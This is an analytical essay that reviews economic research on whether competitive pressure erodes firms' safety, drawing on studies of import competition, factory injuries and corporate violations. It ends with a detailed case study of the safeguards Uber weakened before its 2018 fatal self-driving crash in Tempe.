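James March and Zur Shapira reported in 1987 that managers pay little attention to estimates of probability and a great deal to critical performance targets. They later described managers as focusing on either a target or a survival point, the level of performance at which the firm fails. In their account, a manager who is below target and focused on reaching it takes more risks as the gap widens. The same manager becomes more cautious when focused on the survival point, because each bad result looks like a step toward failure.

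Audia and Greve (2006) argued in *Less Likely to Fail* that two firms with equally bad results could react in opposite ways, depending on their resources. A large firm can absorb years of poor results, so it is far from failing and its managers focus on their performance target. They tested this with data on 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, treating factory expansion as the risky choice because a shipyard is hard to sell if orders dry up. As results fell further below target, small firms took fewer risks, while large firms took more or didn't change.

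Eleven firms in one industry provide limited evidence. Studies of individuals give the theory some further support, though their settings are very different from corporate decision-making. *Aspirations or survival* (2021) reports four randomized experiments. In the first, people who focused on a target chose the risky option more often when they were below it than when they were above it. Boyle and Shapira studied champions competing on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in *The liability of leading*. Leaders concentrated on their target, while trailing players shifted their attention between the target and survival.

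Clark Gilbert's 2005 study, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, found that a firm can speed up its investment and freeze its routines at the same time. It followed American newspapers as the internet began to endanger their advertising income. Managers who saw the internet as a threat invested in it, sometimes heavily, but the same fear made them more rigid in how they used the money. They tightened central control, experimented less, and produced websites that looked much like the printed paper. Newspapers loosened these routines when they separated the online business from the print one and let outsiders influence its decisions.

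The newspapers would have looked like fast movers to anyone who saw only their budgets. A manufacturer that behaved the same way might invest heavily in a new technology but check it with safety procedures designed for the old one. Its safety margin could then be thin even though nobody had cut anything.

### From a faster firm to a thinner margin

Together, the theories suggest that a firm is most likely to rush when it has plenty of money, is roughly level with its rival, can't simply buy that rival, and has managers who think the rival is close to success. Few real firms meet all these conditions. Uber in 2016 had cash and an alarmed chief executive, but its software was far behind Waymo's. The pre-emption argument predicts that Uber would hurry, while the 2005 model predicts that it would become discouraged unless it saw a way to catch up.

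None of this research measures safety margins. Aghion and colleagues counted patents, which don't record how long a product was tested. The "risk" in Audia and Greve's study is the risk of losing money on a factory, and a manager who avoids that risk isn't necessarily careful about accidents. A small shipbuilder too frightened to expand might also skip tests or maintenance, because both choices save cash.

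Freezing can be dangerous in other ways. If threatened managers take in less information and make more of the decisions themselves, a test engineer's warning is less likely to reach someone who can act on it. But a firm that clings to its routines also keeps its established safety checks, which may be adequate if the product hasn't changed. Withdrawal removes the hazards of the new product, but it may leave an old factory running toward a known closing date, with managers who have little reason to worry about injury costs that arrive after it closes.

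A firm that hurries can save time by hiring more engineers, running tests in parallel, or launching a simpler product. It can also end up launching a worse one. In Dutta, Lach and Rustichini's model, one firm launches a low-quality version early, while the other keeps developing, sells a better version later and makes more profit. The early firm may well be the incumbent. The model concerns quality that buyers will pay for, which need not include safety.

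Suppose two threatened firms each bring a launch forward by six months. One doubles its test fleet and completes every planned mile, while the other drives only half the planned miles. Both may file the same number of patents and report similar research budgets, though the first may spend more. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the testing plans from before the threat and the logs from after it or, failing that, injury records.

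## What happens to safety across many firms when competition rises?

McManus and Schaur ran what is probably the closest thing to a direct statistical test of whether competitive threat reduces safety. Their theory predicts more injuries at firms that may soon close. To test it, they combined factory injury records with data on imports from China. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, collected the records from tens of thousands of manufacturing plants each year from 1996. Over the same period, Chinese imports grew very quickly in some American industries and much more slowly in others. The records cover factories with and without serious accidents, so they avoid much of the selection bias in studies of disasters.

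### Chinese imports and factory injuries

McManus and Schaur used 473,014 yearly reports from 172,188 plants between 1996 and 2007, covering about half of American manufacturing employment. Each plant reported its injuries, illnesses and total hours worked, from which they calculated cases per 100 full-time workers. The average was about 10 a year. The smallest plants are missing because for most of the period OSHA surveyed only those with at least 40 employees.

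Comparing imports directly with injuries would be misleading. If Americans want more furniture, imports rise, but American furniture factories also get busier and may hire inexperienced workers who get hurt. Imports and injuries would then rise together even though competition threatened no firm.

To get around this, McManus and Schaur first looked at China's sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. If Chinese furniture sales rose there too, the likely cause was that Chinese factories had become more productive or trade had become cheaper. They then kept only the part of American import growth that could be predicted from those sales. The method would fail if demand for furniture had risen in all nine countries at once.

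McManus and Schaur's second method used a change in trade policy. Until 2001, Congress had to renew China's low tariffs every year, and a refusal would have raised them by about 31 percentage points for the average plant's industry. In 2001 the United States made the low rates permanent. The tariffs stayed the same, but Chinese exporters could now invest in selling to America without fearing a sudden increase. The threat of higher tariffs had protected some American industries more than others, so the researchers compared how each industry's injury rate changed from before 2001 to after.

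The table gives estimates of how many percentage points each kind of import shock added to the growth of a plant's injury rate over five years. Serious injuries are those that killed a worker, kept one off work or forced a change of duties. An asterisk marks a statistically significant estimate, one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Plant size | All injuries, import growth | All injuries, tariff change | Serious injuries, import growth | Serious injuries, tariff change |
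|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (about 35 workers) | +13.0* | +5.8* | +7.5 | +5.3* |
| Median (about 90 workers) | +10.4* | +3.0 | +4.8 | +0.2 |
| Large (about 370 workers) | +6.5 | −1.4 | +0.8 | −7.7* |

The import-growth columns show the effect of average import growth over five years, which McManus and Schaur give as 128%. That figure is a difference in logarithms, so imports reached about 3.6 times their starting level. In the 2016 published version, they estimate that injury risk at the smallest plants rose by 13%, which they value as equivalent to a 1% to 2% wage cut.

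Injury rates were falling throughout the period, by about 29% over five years at a typical plant, so an extra 10 points mostly meant that a factory became safer more slowly than it otherwise would have. Even so, McManus and Schaur roughly estimate in their 2014 working paper that Chinese import growth accounted for between 62,000 and 90,000 injuries and illnesses a year. Plants with fewer than 50 workers had about one extra case per 100 workers, compared with 0.04 at plants with 1,000 or more.

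The estimate of 6.5 points for large plants has a margin of error from about −2 to +15, so it doesn't show that they were unaffected. McManus and Schaur also assumed that the effect shrinks steadily with the logarithm of a plant's size. Both methods show that small plants suffered more, but under that assumption the effect disappears at around 3,000 workers by the first method and at only about 320 by the second.

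Workers sometimes hide minor injuries for fear of being fired, and may stop hiding them once they expect the plant to close, so a change in reporting could look like a change in safety. The results for serious injuries matter because these are harder to hide. For serious injuries, the import-growth estimate at small plants falls by almost half and is no longer significant. McManus and Schaur describe these results as consistent with their main ones. The pattern across plant sizes supports that description, but the evidence is clearly weaker.

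The timing also fits the theory only partly. A manager who expects the plant to close should start neglecting safety soon after the threat appears. After the tariff change, the estimated effect at small plants was about zero in the first year, 2 points after two years and nearly 6 after five. The delay may be because the imports took time to arrive. But the estimates leave out every plant that closed during the five years, because a plant had to appear in the data at both the start and the end. Those plants had the strongest reason to neglect safety, so the effect on them may have been larger. Alternatively, the estimates may reflect something slower than a manager's reaction to the threat, such as surviving plants putting off the replacement of old machines.

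### Safer industries, more dangerous factories

Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, used the same eight countries to isolate the import shock and got what looks like the opposite result. They compared whole industries between 1992 and 2011. Moving from an industry at the first quartile of Chinese imports to one at the third was associated with about 0.9 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year, or 12% of the average. The result for serious injuries was weaker in yearly data but strong when they compared changes over the whole two decades.

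The proposed explanation is that imports destroyed dangerous jobs faster than safe ones. The link was stronger in industries with many production workers. Where imports were high, the share of people in the safest fifth of occupations rose, while the share in the most dangerous fifth fell.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 assembly workers, with 15 injuries per 100 workers a year, and 1,000 office workers, with 1 per 100. The overall rate is 8. Imports then eliminate half the assembly jobs, and managers at the surviving plants push the remaining assembly workers so hard that their injury rate rises to 16.5. The industry now has about 92 injuries among 1,500 workers, so its official injury rate falls to about 6.2, even though the work has become more dangerous for the remaining assembly workers.

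Lai and colleagues say that their findings don't contradict McManus and Schaur's, and mathematically both can be true. Closing a foundry improves an industry's average safety without anyone becoming more careful, so changes within plants are more relevant to whether managers cut safety.

However, when they tried the second method themselves, using the 2001 tariff change, they found that injury rates in the more and less exposed industries were already following different trends before 2001, so later differences may have had some other cause. The problem may be smaller in data on individual plants. Still, it makes the import-growth estimates look more reliable by comparison, and those are the ones that weaken when only serious injuries are counted.

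### Fear or a shortage of money?

A plant that loses sales to imports usually runs short of cash just as its managers start to worry about closure, so researchers can't separate the two from injury figures alone. To find out why safety suffers, Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023) also used Chinese imports to eight other countries. They found that firms had less money to invest in safety and that workers who feared for their jobs complied less with safety procedures. According to a summary from Temple University's Fox School of Business (2025), import competition reduced firms' revenue and market share, and heavy and binge drinking increased, especially among men.

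Neither mechanism requires a manager to take risks with safety to beat a rival. In the second, the factory workers are the ones who are afraid, and the safety margin can shrink without any decision that an investigator could find in the records.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rise with a firm's debt and after a negative shock to its cash flow, and fall after a positive one. The fall after a positive shock suggests that these firms had been skipping precautions they would have paid for if they could. They also found that firms with higher injury rates were worth substantially less, so skipping precautions probably didn't benefit shareholders either.

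Customers seem to face a similar risk. Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam found in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (2017) that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to have a product recall, and that their recalls were more severe.

If imports affect safety mainly because they leave firms short of money, the evidence has limited relevance to a rich incumbent that can afford guard rails.

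### Two papers that disagree

In *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety*, Islam, Loriot and Rahman (2025) found that firms facing intense competition break workplace-safety rules more often and pay higher penalties. Violations got significantly worse after cuts in import tariffs, which the study used as outside shocks to competition. Pressure from stock analysts strengthened the effect and unions weakened it.

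Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct*, found instead that firms in their data committed fewer violations and paid lower penalties when they faced greater competitive threat. The same pattern held after tariff cuts.

The sample covers 8,427 listed American companies from 2000 to 2018, excluding banks and utilities. The measure of threat is a score called fluidity, which compares a firm's description of its products in its annual report with the changes rivals have made to theirs. The score rises when rivals start describing products the firm already sells. The violations come from a database of federal enforcement cases. At least one violation occurred in 17% of the yearly observations in the lowest third of threat scores, compared with 7.4% of those in the highest third.

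Part of that gap reflects differences between the firms in each group. Firms had about nine times as many assets, on average, in years with a violation as in years without one, and big industrial companies have more sites for inspectors to visit. But the relationship remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for size, industry, profitability and several other characteristics. It also held for violations against employees alone, which include workplace safety violations but also others, such as discrimination. In a smaller sample with OSHA data, a typical difference in the threat score was associated with about 0.7 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year.

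Some of their other evidence is weaker than it sounds. They report that threatened firms spend more on worker safety, but they measured the part of overhead spending per employee that a firm's sales don't explain, which could include many things besides safety. The results on penalties mostly reflect other kinds of misconduct. Workplace-safety cases made up about 40% of all violations but only 0.7% of the total penalty amount, while a small number of cases under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, accounted for nearly a quarter of it.

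The two papers clash most directly in their tariff tests. Chen and colleagues identified 36 unusually large tariff cuts and compared affected firms with others for three years before and three years after each cut. They estimate that penalties at affected firms fell by about 18.6% relative to the others. That percentage is hard to take literally, because nearly nine out of ten company-years had no penalty and their method combines the chance of a penalty with its size. The result only just reaches statistical significance, and they are cautious about claiming that competition caused the fall.

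Chen and colleagues' tariff test also covers violations of every kind, while Islam and colleagues looked only at workplace safety. Both could be right if firms exposed to imports cheated the government less or polluted less but became less safe for workers. Chen and colleagues did find fewer employee violations, but that result comes from the fluidity score, so it doesn't settle what happened to workplace safety after the tariff cuts.

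A firm that loses business to imports may also close American factories, which would leave inspectors fewer places to find violations. Its remaining plants could become more dangerous while the firm as a whole receives fewer penalties, much as in the industry averages. In the tariff test, Chen and colleagues adjusted for a firm's assets but not for how many Americans it employed. Lai and colleagues found no support for an effect of imports on safety violations across industries.

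The kind of competition probably matters too. Cheaper imports of much the same product force a firm to cut costs. A high fluidity score means rivals are moving into a firm's product area, where customers may care about more than price. Islam and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on whether a firm's strategy was to cut costs or to make a distinctive product, and Deng and colleagues found less harm where products were more distinctive. A firm also loses more by getting caught if customers and staff can easily go elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report that in the most threatened third of firms, share prices fell by about 1.2% more than expected in the 30 days after news of an employee-related violation. In the least threatened third, the fall was 0.2%, too small to distinguish from chance.

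This explanation helps explain the fluidity results but not the tariff tests, since a tariff cut should bring much the same kind of competition in both papers. Chen and colleagues also found fewer violations at firms with more debt, which is hard to reconcile with Cohn and Wardlaw's finding on injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw's result deserves more weight because they set out to isolate the effect of finance, whereas Chen and colleagues used debt only as a control variable.

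Most of the evidence within firms and plants suggests that competition from cheap imports makes factory workers less safe. These studies are not fully independent, because McManus and Schaur used the same regulator's injury data as Deng and colleagues, and similar methods for isolating the import shock. The evidence on competition in general is mixed, and Chen and colleagues give a good reason to expect this.

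### Competition that makes people hurry

Factories facing cheap imports needed to save money, not beat a rival to market. Research on other kinds of pressure is closer to the case of a firm that has cash but thinks a rival is about to launch.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more of the cars they tested. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Drivers choose the station and most want a pass, but the exhaust harms other people. Competition can therefore weaken a safeguard even if no station is near bankruptcy, if customers prefer the weaker version and someone else bears the harm. The reputational penalty that Chen and colleagues describe would be reversed here, because a reputation for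 leniency brings in business.

The closest parallel to hurried technical work comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied scientists who determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Spending longer on a structure improves it but raises the risk that another team publishes first. The most promising proteins attract the most teams, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush the most important work and do it worst.

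Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records objective measures of each structure's quality and dates that show how long the work took. They estimated how promising each protein had looked beforehand. The more promising proteins attracted more competition, and teams finished those structures faster and to a lower standard.

Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which would lower the quality of the work even without competition. To account for this, Hill and Stein looked at groups whose job was to fill in the database and who cared less about publishing first. These groups also worked on promising proteins, but the link between promise and poor quality was weaker for them. Most case studies of companies lack this kind of comparison with unthreatened competitors.

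The study shows scientists giving up quality for speed when a rival might finish first, even when they are not short of money. But it measures the quality of research results rather than safety, and a low-quality protein structure rarely hurts anyone. The scientists also risk losing credit, rather than their laboratories, if they finish second.

### Does any of this apply to a large, rich company?

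McManus and Schaur's table shows no effect at large plants, but that doesn't establish that big, well-funded firms maintain safety when competition rises. They measured the size of the plant, and a factory with 50 workers may belong to a company with 50,000. They also had no direct measure of how close a plant was to closure, so they used plant size as a proxy. In their theory, large plants are safer because imports are less likely to close them. The missing effect may therefore mean only that the large plants weren't in much danger, in which case it isn't evidence of what a large firm does when its survival is threatened.

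The companies Chen and colleagues studied are more like the incumbents in question, since all are publicly listed and many are large. The lower rate of violations held at every level of profitability, so it doesn't seem to be limited to the most successful firms. However, a high fluidity score means only that rivals are moving in on a firm's products, which for most firms would be a problem but not a threat to their survival. The researchers in these studies didn't ask managers whether they thought their company would survive.

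Injury and violation figures are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, because losing a rarely needed backup would seldom change them. They measure little of the harm to people outside the company, such as pedestrians near a test vehicle, because employers' records don't include those injuries.

The statistical evidence moderately supports the idea that competition makes small factories less safe, probably in large part because they run out of money. It gives little support to the idea that rich companies cut protections that inspectors and customers can see. It leaves open whether they cut testing time to beat a rival. Hill and Stein's evidence from laboratories is a better guide to that question than the evidence from factories.

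## Did fear of self-driving rivals lead Uber to cut its test safeguards?

A single company's records can sometimes show what injury statistics can't, which is whether a rich company cut its testing safeguards to beat a rival. Uber's records are unusually full. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber had weakened three safeguards that might have saved her. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, programmed its system to hold back hard braking, and reduced the number of safety operators in the car from two to one. Uber gave different reasons for each decision, so each has to be judged separately against the four tests.

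### What Uber's managers feared

Kalanick's fear of Google went back to at least early 2015. Google had invested $258 million in Uber in 2013, and Kalanick had hoped the two companies would work together. In January 2015, Google's best-known self-driving engineer, Chris Urmson, talked at the Detroit auto show about a fleet of robot taxis. Kalanick asked a Google executive on Uber's board for a meeting with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. A few months later he wrote that, without a meeting, Uber had to assume that "Google is competing in the short term." Business Insider's *Travis Kalanick used to think of Larry Page and Google* quotes the emails, which came out at the 2018 trial of Waymo's trade-secrets lawsuit against Uber. They are stronger evidence than his interviews because he wrote them in private, long before there was a crash to explain.

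Uber hired a group of robotics engineers from Carnegie Mellon University and set up the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in Pittsburgh that year. In September 2015 Kalanick said on television that Uber did not want to be like the taxi industry before it (Skift, 2015). A year later he told Bloomberg that without its own self-driving car "we're not going to have any business" (reprinted in brandknewmag). In his interview with Carson he said the danger was years away, not a decade, and admitted that Uber was still catching up. In 2018 he testified that the threat from Google had led Uber to buy a self-driving startup (AP, 2018).

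Uber stayed far behind Waymo. In April 2017, Waymo invited the public to sign up for free rides around Phoenix, where Uber was also testing (Business Insider, *Waymo started a war with Uber, and it could be Uber's downfall*). *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), which drew on 100 pages of company documents obtained by The New York Times, reported that as of March 2018 Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona. Waymo had averaged nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California the year before. Differences in the roads they drove on are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 to 1.

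Kalanick lost his job in mid-2017, before Uber made at least one, and probably two, of the three changes. His successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, considered closing the self-driving program when he took over in August, but then decided that it had long-term value, according to Matousek in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*. ATG's managers now also had to worry about the threat to their own unit.

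In November 2018 Business Insider published an investigation based on interviews with seven current and former ATG employees and on internal emails and meeting notes. The employees alleged that the unit's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would cancel the project and end their jobs, which paid directors about $1 million a year. Eric Meyhofer, who ran ATG, liked to say that the unit needed to "sizzle". To impress Khosrowshahi, the leaders planned to take him for a ride around April 2018 and hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year.

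These allegations are anonymous, and some of the people making them clearly disliked their bosses. But within a week of the crash, The New York Times had reported the planned ride and the staff's anxiety about it.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. In the table, lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the automated system did |
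|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her by lidar as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown", predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Reclassified her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
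| 1.2 | 43.2 | Recognized a bicycle directly ahead, with no room left to steer around it, and began a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Gave up control when the operator turned the wheel |

Uber's engineers had not programmed the system to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The system also discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it couldn't detect that Herzberg was walking steadily into the car's path. Software this immature would have been dangerous at any company that relied on it. Uber had good reason to know about the problem with pedestrians outside crosswalks, because its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met people crossing that way, and it used motorized dummies to train them for such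 encounters.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would still have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again with about one second left. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

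### Volvo's emergency braking

The XC90's own emergency braking worked whenever a person was driving Uber's cars and shut off whenever Uber's system took over.

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded in Tempe, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them, the car avoided her without needing to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

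Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, when the real car was traveling between 43 and 44 mph, at the top of the range in which the system could respond to pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, drove an XC90 at the same speed toward a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

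Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for not running both systems at once. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

Uber solved both problems before it resumed testing on public roads on December 20, 2018. It moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would have priority. Its engineers did this during the nine months when the cars were off public roads, while they had many other things to fix.

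The decision passes the timing test, but only weakly, because almost any decision at Uber would have passed it. Uber announced its partnership with Volvo in August 2016, well after Kalanick began to worry about Google. The decision probably passes the gain test too, because it let Uber start driving without first solving the conflict.

No public document connects Uber's decision to Waymo, any other rival or a deadline. Volvo also agreed with the technical explanation, which lends it some support, although Volvo was Uber's business partner and not a neutral witness.

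The technical explanation shows why the two systems couldn't run together, but not why Uber tested on public roads at up to 45 mph before fixing the problem, or why its own emergency braking was in some respects weaker than the system it had switched off. Any developer that fitted similar radars to this car would have met the same conflict, whether or not it faced a threatening rival. A company in a hurry might respond as Uber did, but so might one where nobody was responsible for asking what the Volvo system had been protecting against.

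### The one-second delay

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or increasing the braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed. The system then did not brake for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this pause began.

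After the second was up, the system braked as hard as those limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

The NTSB didn't estimate how much difference earlier braking would have made. The following figures are a rough calculation from the speeds it recorded, and not a finding of the investigation. When the suppression began, the car was traveling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 meters per second, and was about 22.3 meters (73 feet) from the point of impact. For constant braking,

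v² = u² − 2ad

where v is the speed at impact, u the starting speed, a the deceleration and d the distance. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39, with roughly a fifth of the energy. It would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, which is time enough to walk another two feet or so.

But Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up would have prevented this. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only about 1.2 seconds left. Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because the car would still have been going about 35 mph at impact. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³. By the same calculation, the impact speed would then have been about 23 mph.

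Uber told the NTSB that it delayed braking because the software often detected hazards that weren't there, and braking hard in traffic for no reason is dangerous. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB did not say that needless braking caused them, but they show that the concern was reasonable. Its investigators accepted that a momentary delay might make technical sense in a system still under development. They objected to combining the delay with a design that would not brake just to soften an impact.

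Business Insider's investigation suggests another motive. In November 2017 a member of ATG's product team circulated a document, asking engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics" and to allow only one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration. Two days later several engineers emailed that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. This was probably the same feature the NTSB described, although the NTSB doesn't give a date for it. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother.

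The engineers gave a different reason in their email. They wrote that emergency maneuvers had "real-world risk" if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention. Engineers may well have been discussing a change like this for longer than two days, so the two-day gap is only suggestive. Within weeks, the engineers had partly restored hard swerving but kept the restriction on braking. They would have had little reason to bring back swerving if their only aim had been a comfortable ride.

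If the dates match, the timing of the cut to this safeguard fits both threats. Uber's gain is less clear. The delay didn't save money, but it spared Uber from having to fix the false alarms before driving on public roads, and it may have made the cars look more advanced than they were.

The product team's document shows pressure to perform well at a demonstration, while in their email the engineers gave safety as the reason for the change. Neither document mentions a rival in the passages that Business Insider published. Any developer with immature software has to deal with false alarms, so a company with no rivals might also have chosen some version of the delay. It is harder to see why such a company would have ruled out hard braking when a collision was certain, but Uber's engineers could have done so simply because they trusted the operator to have intervened already.

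After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay and let its system brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where unnecessary braking is less dangerous and probably less common. The lack of an increase therefore doesn't prove that the original concern was mistaken.

### From two operators to one

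Until the fall of 2017, one person sat behind the wheel of each test car and watched the road, while a second sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and recorded anything unusual. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made recording events easier, and it told the NTSB that using one person per car allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles.

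Uber's test mileage grew substantially before the crash. Its cars drove just over 20,000 miles a week in early March 2017, according to Morris. Matousek reports that their total mileage rose from one million in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash, an average of more than 70,000 miles a week.

Money is unlikely to have been the main reason Uber went from two operators per car to one. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. If each cost the company $60,000 a year, doubling their number would have cost about $15 million a year, or 2.5% of the $600 million that Business Insider's sources said ATG spent annually. Hiring takes time, but training an operator took only about three weeks. Uber could probably have kept two people in each car and still expanded its testing, just more slowly.

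Some employees objected at the time, telling managers that a person alone in the car might find it harder to stay alert over long periods. The new arrangement also required the only person watching the road to look away to use the tablet. One software engineer told Business Insider that this was like having operators look at their phones 10% to 15% of the time.

Uber's spokesperson replied that the company had made the change slowly and that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not to ensure safety. If Uber's managers saw the job that way, they may not have thought they were removing a safeguard. But a second person can still spot problems, and a colleague in the passenger seat would almost certainly have noticed a television show playing on a phone.

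Supervisors did little to make up for the loss of that colleague. The cars had cameras pointed at the operators, but managers rarely checked the video unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and fired nine of them. The operator in the Tempe crash was not one of the 18, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

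On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, emailed an 890-word warning to Meyhofer, to the head of software and to five other executives and lawyers. The Information made the email public that December. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. In *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, Corbett (2018) quotes him as saying that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that several operators seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained. He wanted to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

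Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with ATG's records, which list only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. He may have been counting minor scrapes or damage during manual driving. The records may also be incomplete. Smart Cities Dive reports that he complained of incidents that nobody had promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove onto a sidewalk. Uber answered that its team was focused on returning to the road safely and that its internal safety review had covered the information in the email.

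The email gave senior managers a specific warning and a specific remedy. But they had removed the second operator five months earlier, so it is only weak evidence of why they did so. Published accounts of the email concern training, discipline and damaged cars rather than rivals.

Of the three decisions, this one comes closest to passing all four tests. Uber made the change within weeks of Khosrowshahi's arrival and about two and a half years after Kalanick's emails about Google. Uber's own explanation makes the gain clear. The records also show haste. According to Matousek's summary of the New York Times report, Uber made the change while trying to get ready to launch a self-driving ride service "as quickly as possible." *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) gives the planned launch as December 2018, in Arizona. The records contain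 no statement that Uber was hurrying because of Waymo, or because Khosrowshahi might close the unit.

In a statement attached to the crash report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg suggested instead that ATG dropped the second person because the tablet had made the job easier and "everything was going so well". If so, the cause was complacency rather than fear. Complacency seems odd when the cars still couldn't reliably go 13 miles without help, but a year earlier they had needed help every 0.8 miles, and people inside the program may have paid more attention to the improvement than to how much help the cars still needed. How other self-driving developers staffed their cars is also relevant, because if using one operator was common across the industry, it would need a broader explanation than Uber's fears.

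### A threat to the company or to the unit?

The NTSB blamed the crash partly on ATG's "inadequate safety culture" and did not name competition as a cause. Its investigators focused on how Uber managed safety and how governments regulated testing, so their silence about rivals is only weak evidence that competition played no part.

Not all of ATG's safety gaps came from cuts. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but had never had a safety division, and it had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled those duties without any experience in safety management. IEEE Spectrum reports that the staff worked instead from company values such as "We have a bias for action and accountability". Fear of Google may explain why Uber built the unit so quickly, and a unit built quickly might well lack a safety division, but many young technology companies without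 a dangerous rival would have looked much the same.

The best-documented pressure in late 2017 was the threat to Uber's self-driving unit. Several sources describe managers who wanted to impress the chief executive, Khosrowshahi, who had considered closing their program. To link the cuts to rivals, an investigator would have to show that Waymo's lead caused Khosrowshahi's doubts and that fear of closure led to the cuts.

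The first link is plausible. ATG was far behind, and press reports were suggesting that Khosrowshahi should shut it down. But Uber was already losing enormous sums when he took over, and ATG was spending at least $600 million a year, so he might have demanded proof of progress even if Waymo had not existed. The evidence for the second link comes mainly from people who worked at ATG, and they disagreed. Some told Business Insider that the leaders pushed for a smooth ride so that Khosrowshahi would think the car was further along than it was. An engineer who worked closely with Meyhofer instead blamed poor communication, saying that teams didn't know when others had disabled a feature or when it had failed a track test.

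Bonuses may also have mattered. Several employees said ATG paid some staff extra for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since ended them. It also acknowledged in its 2018 safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". The whole industry counted miles driven without human help, and an operator who knows that managers are watching that number may hesitate to take over.

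Employees also told Business Insider that Meyhofer grew frustrated with people he saw as naysayers. Threat rigidity would predict this in a manager who feared losing the unit, but some managers react that way without any threat.

Kalanick's emails and testimony show that Uber started building self-driving cars largely because it feared Google. Without that fear, Uber would probably have had no test cars in Tempe, where the crash happened. But the fear doesn't explain why the cars had one operator instead of two, and a careful company could have competed with better safeguards.

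Uber's changes after the crash suggest that it had the means to test more safely beforehand. It restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It limited operators to four hours at the wheel per shift. It created a safety department independent of the people developing the cars and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It also changed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks and to keep track of an object's past locations. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

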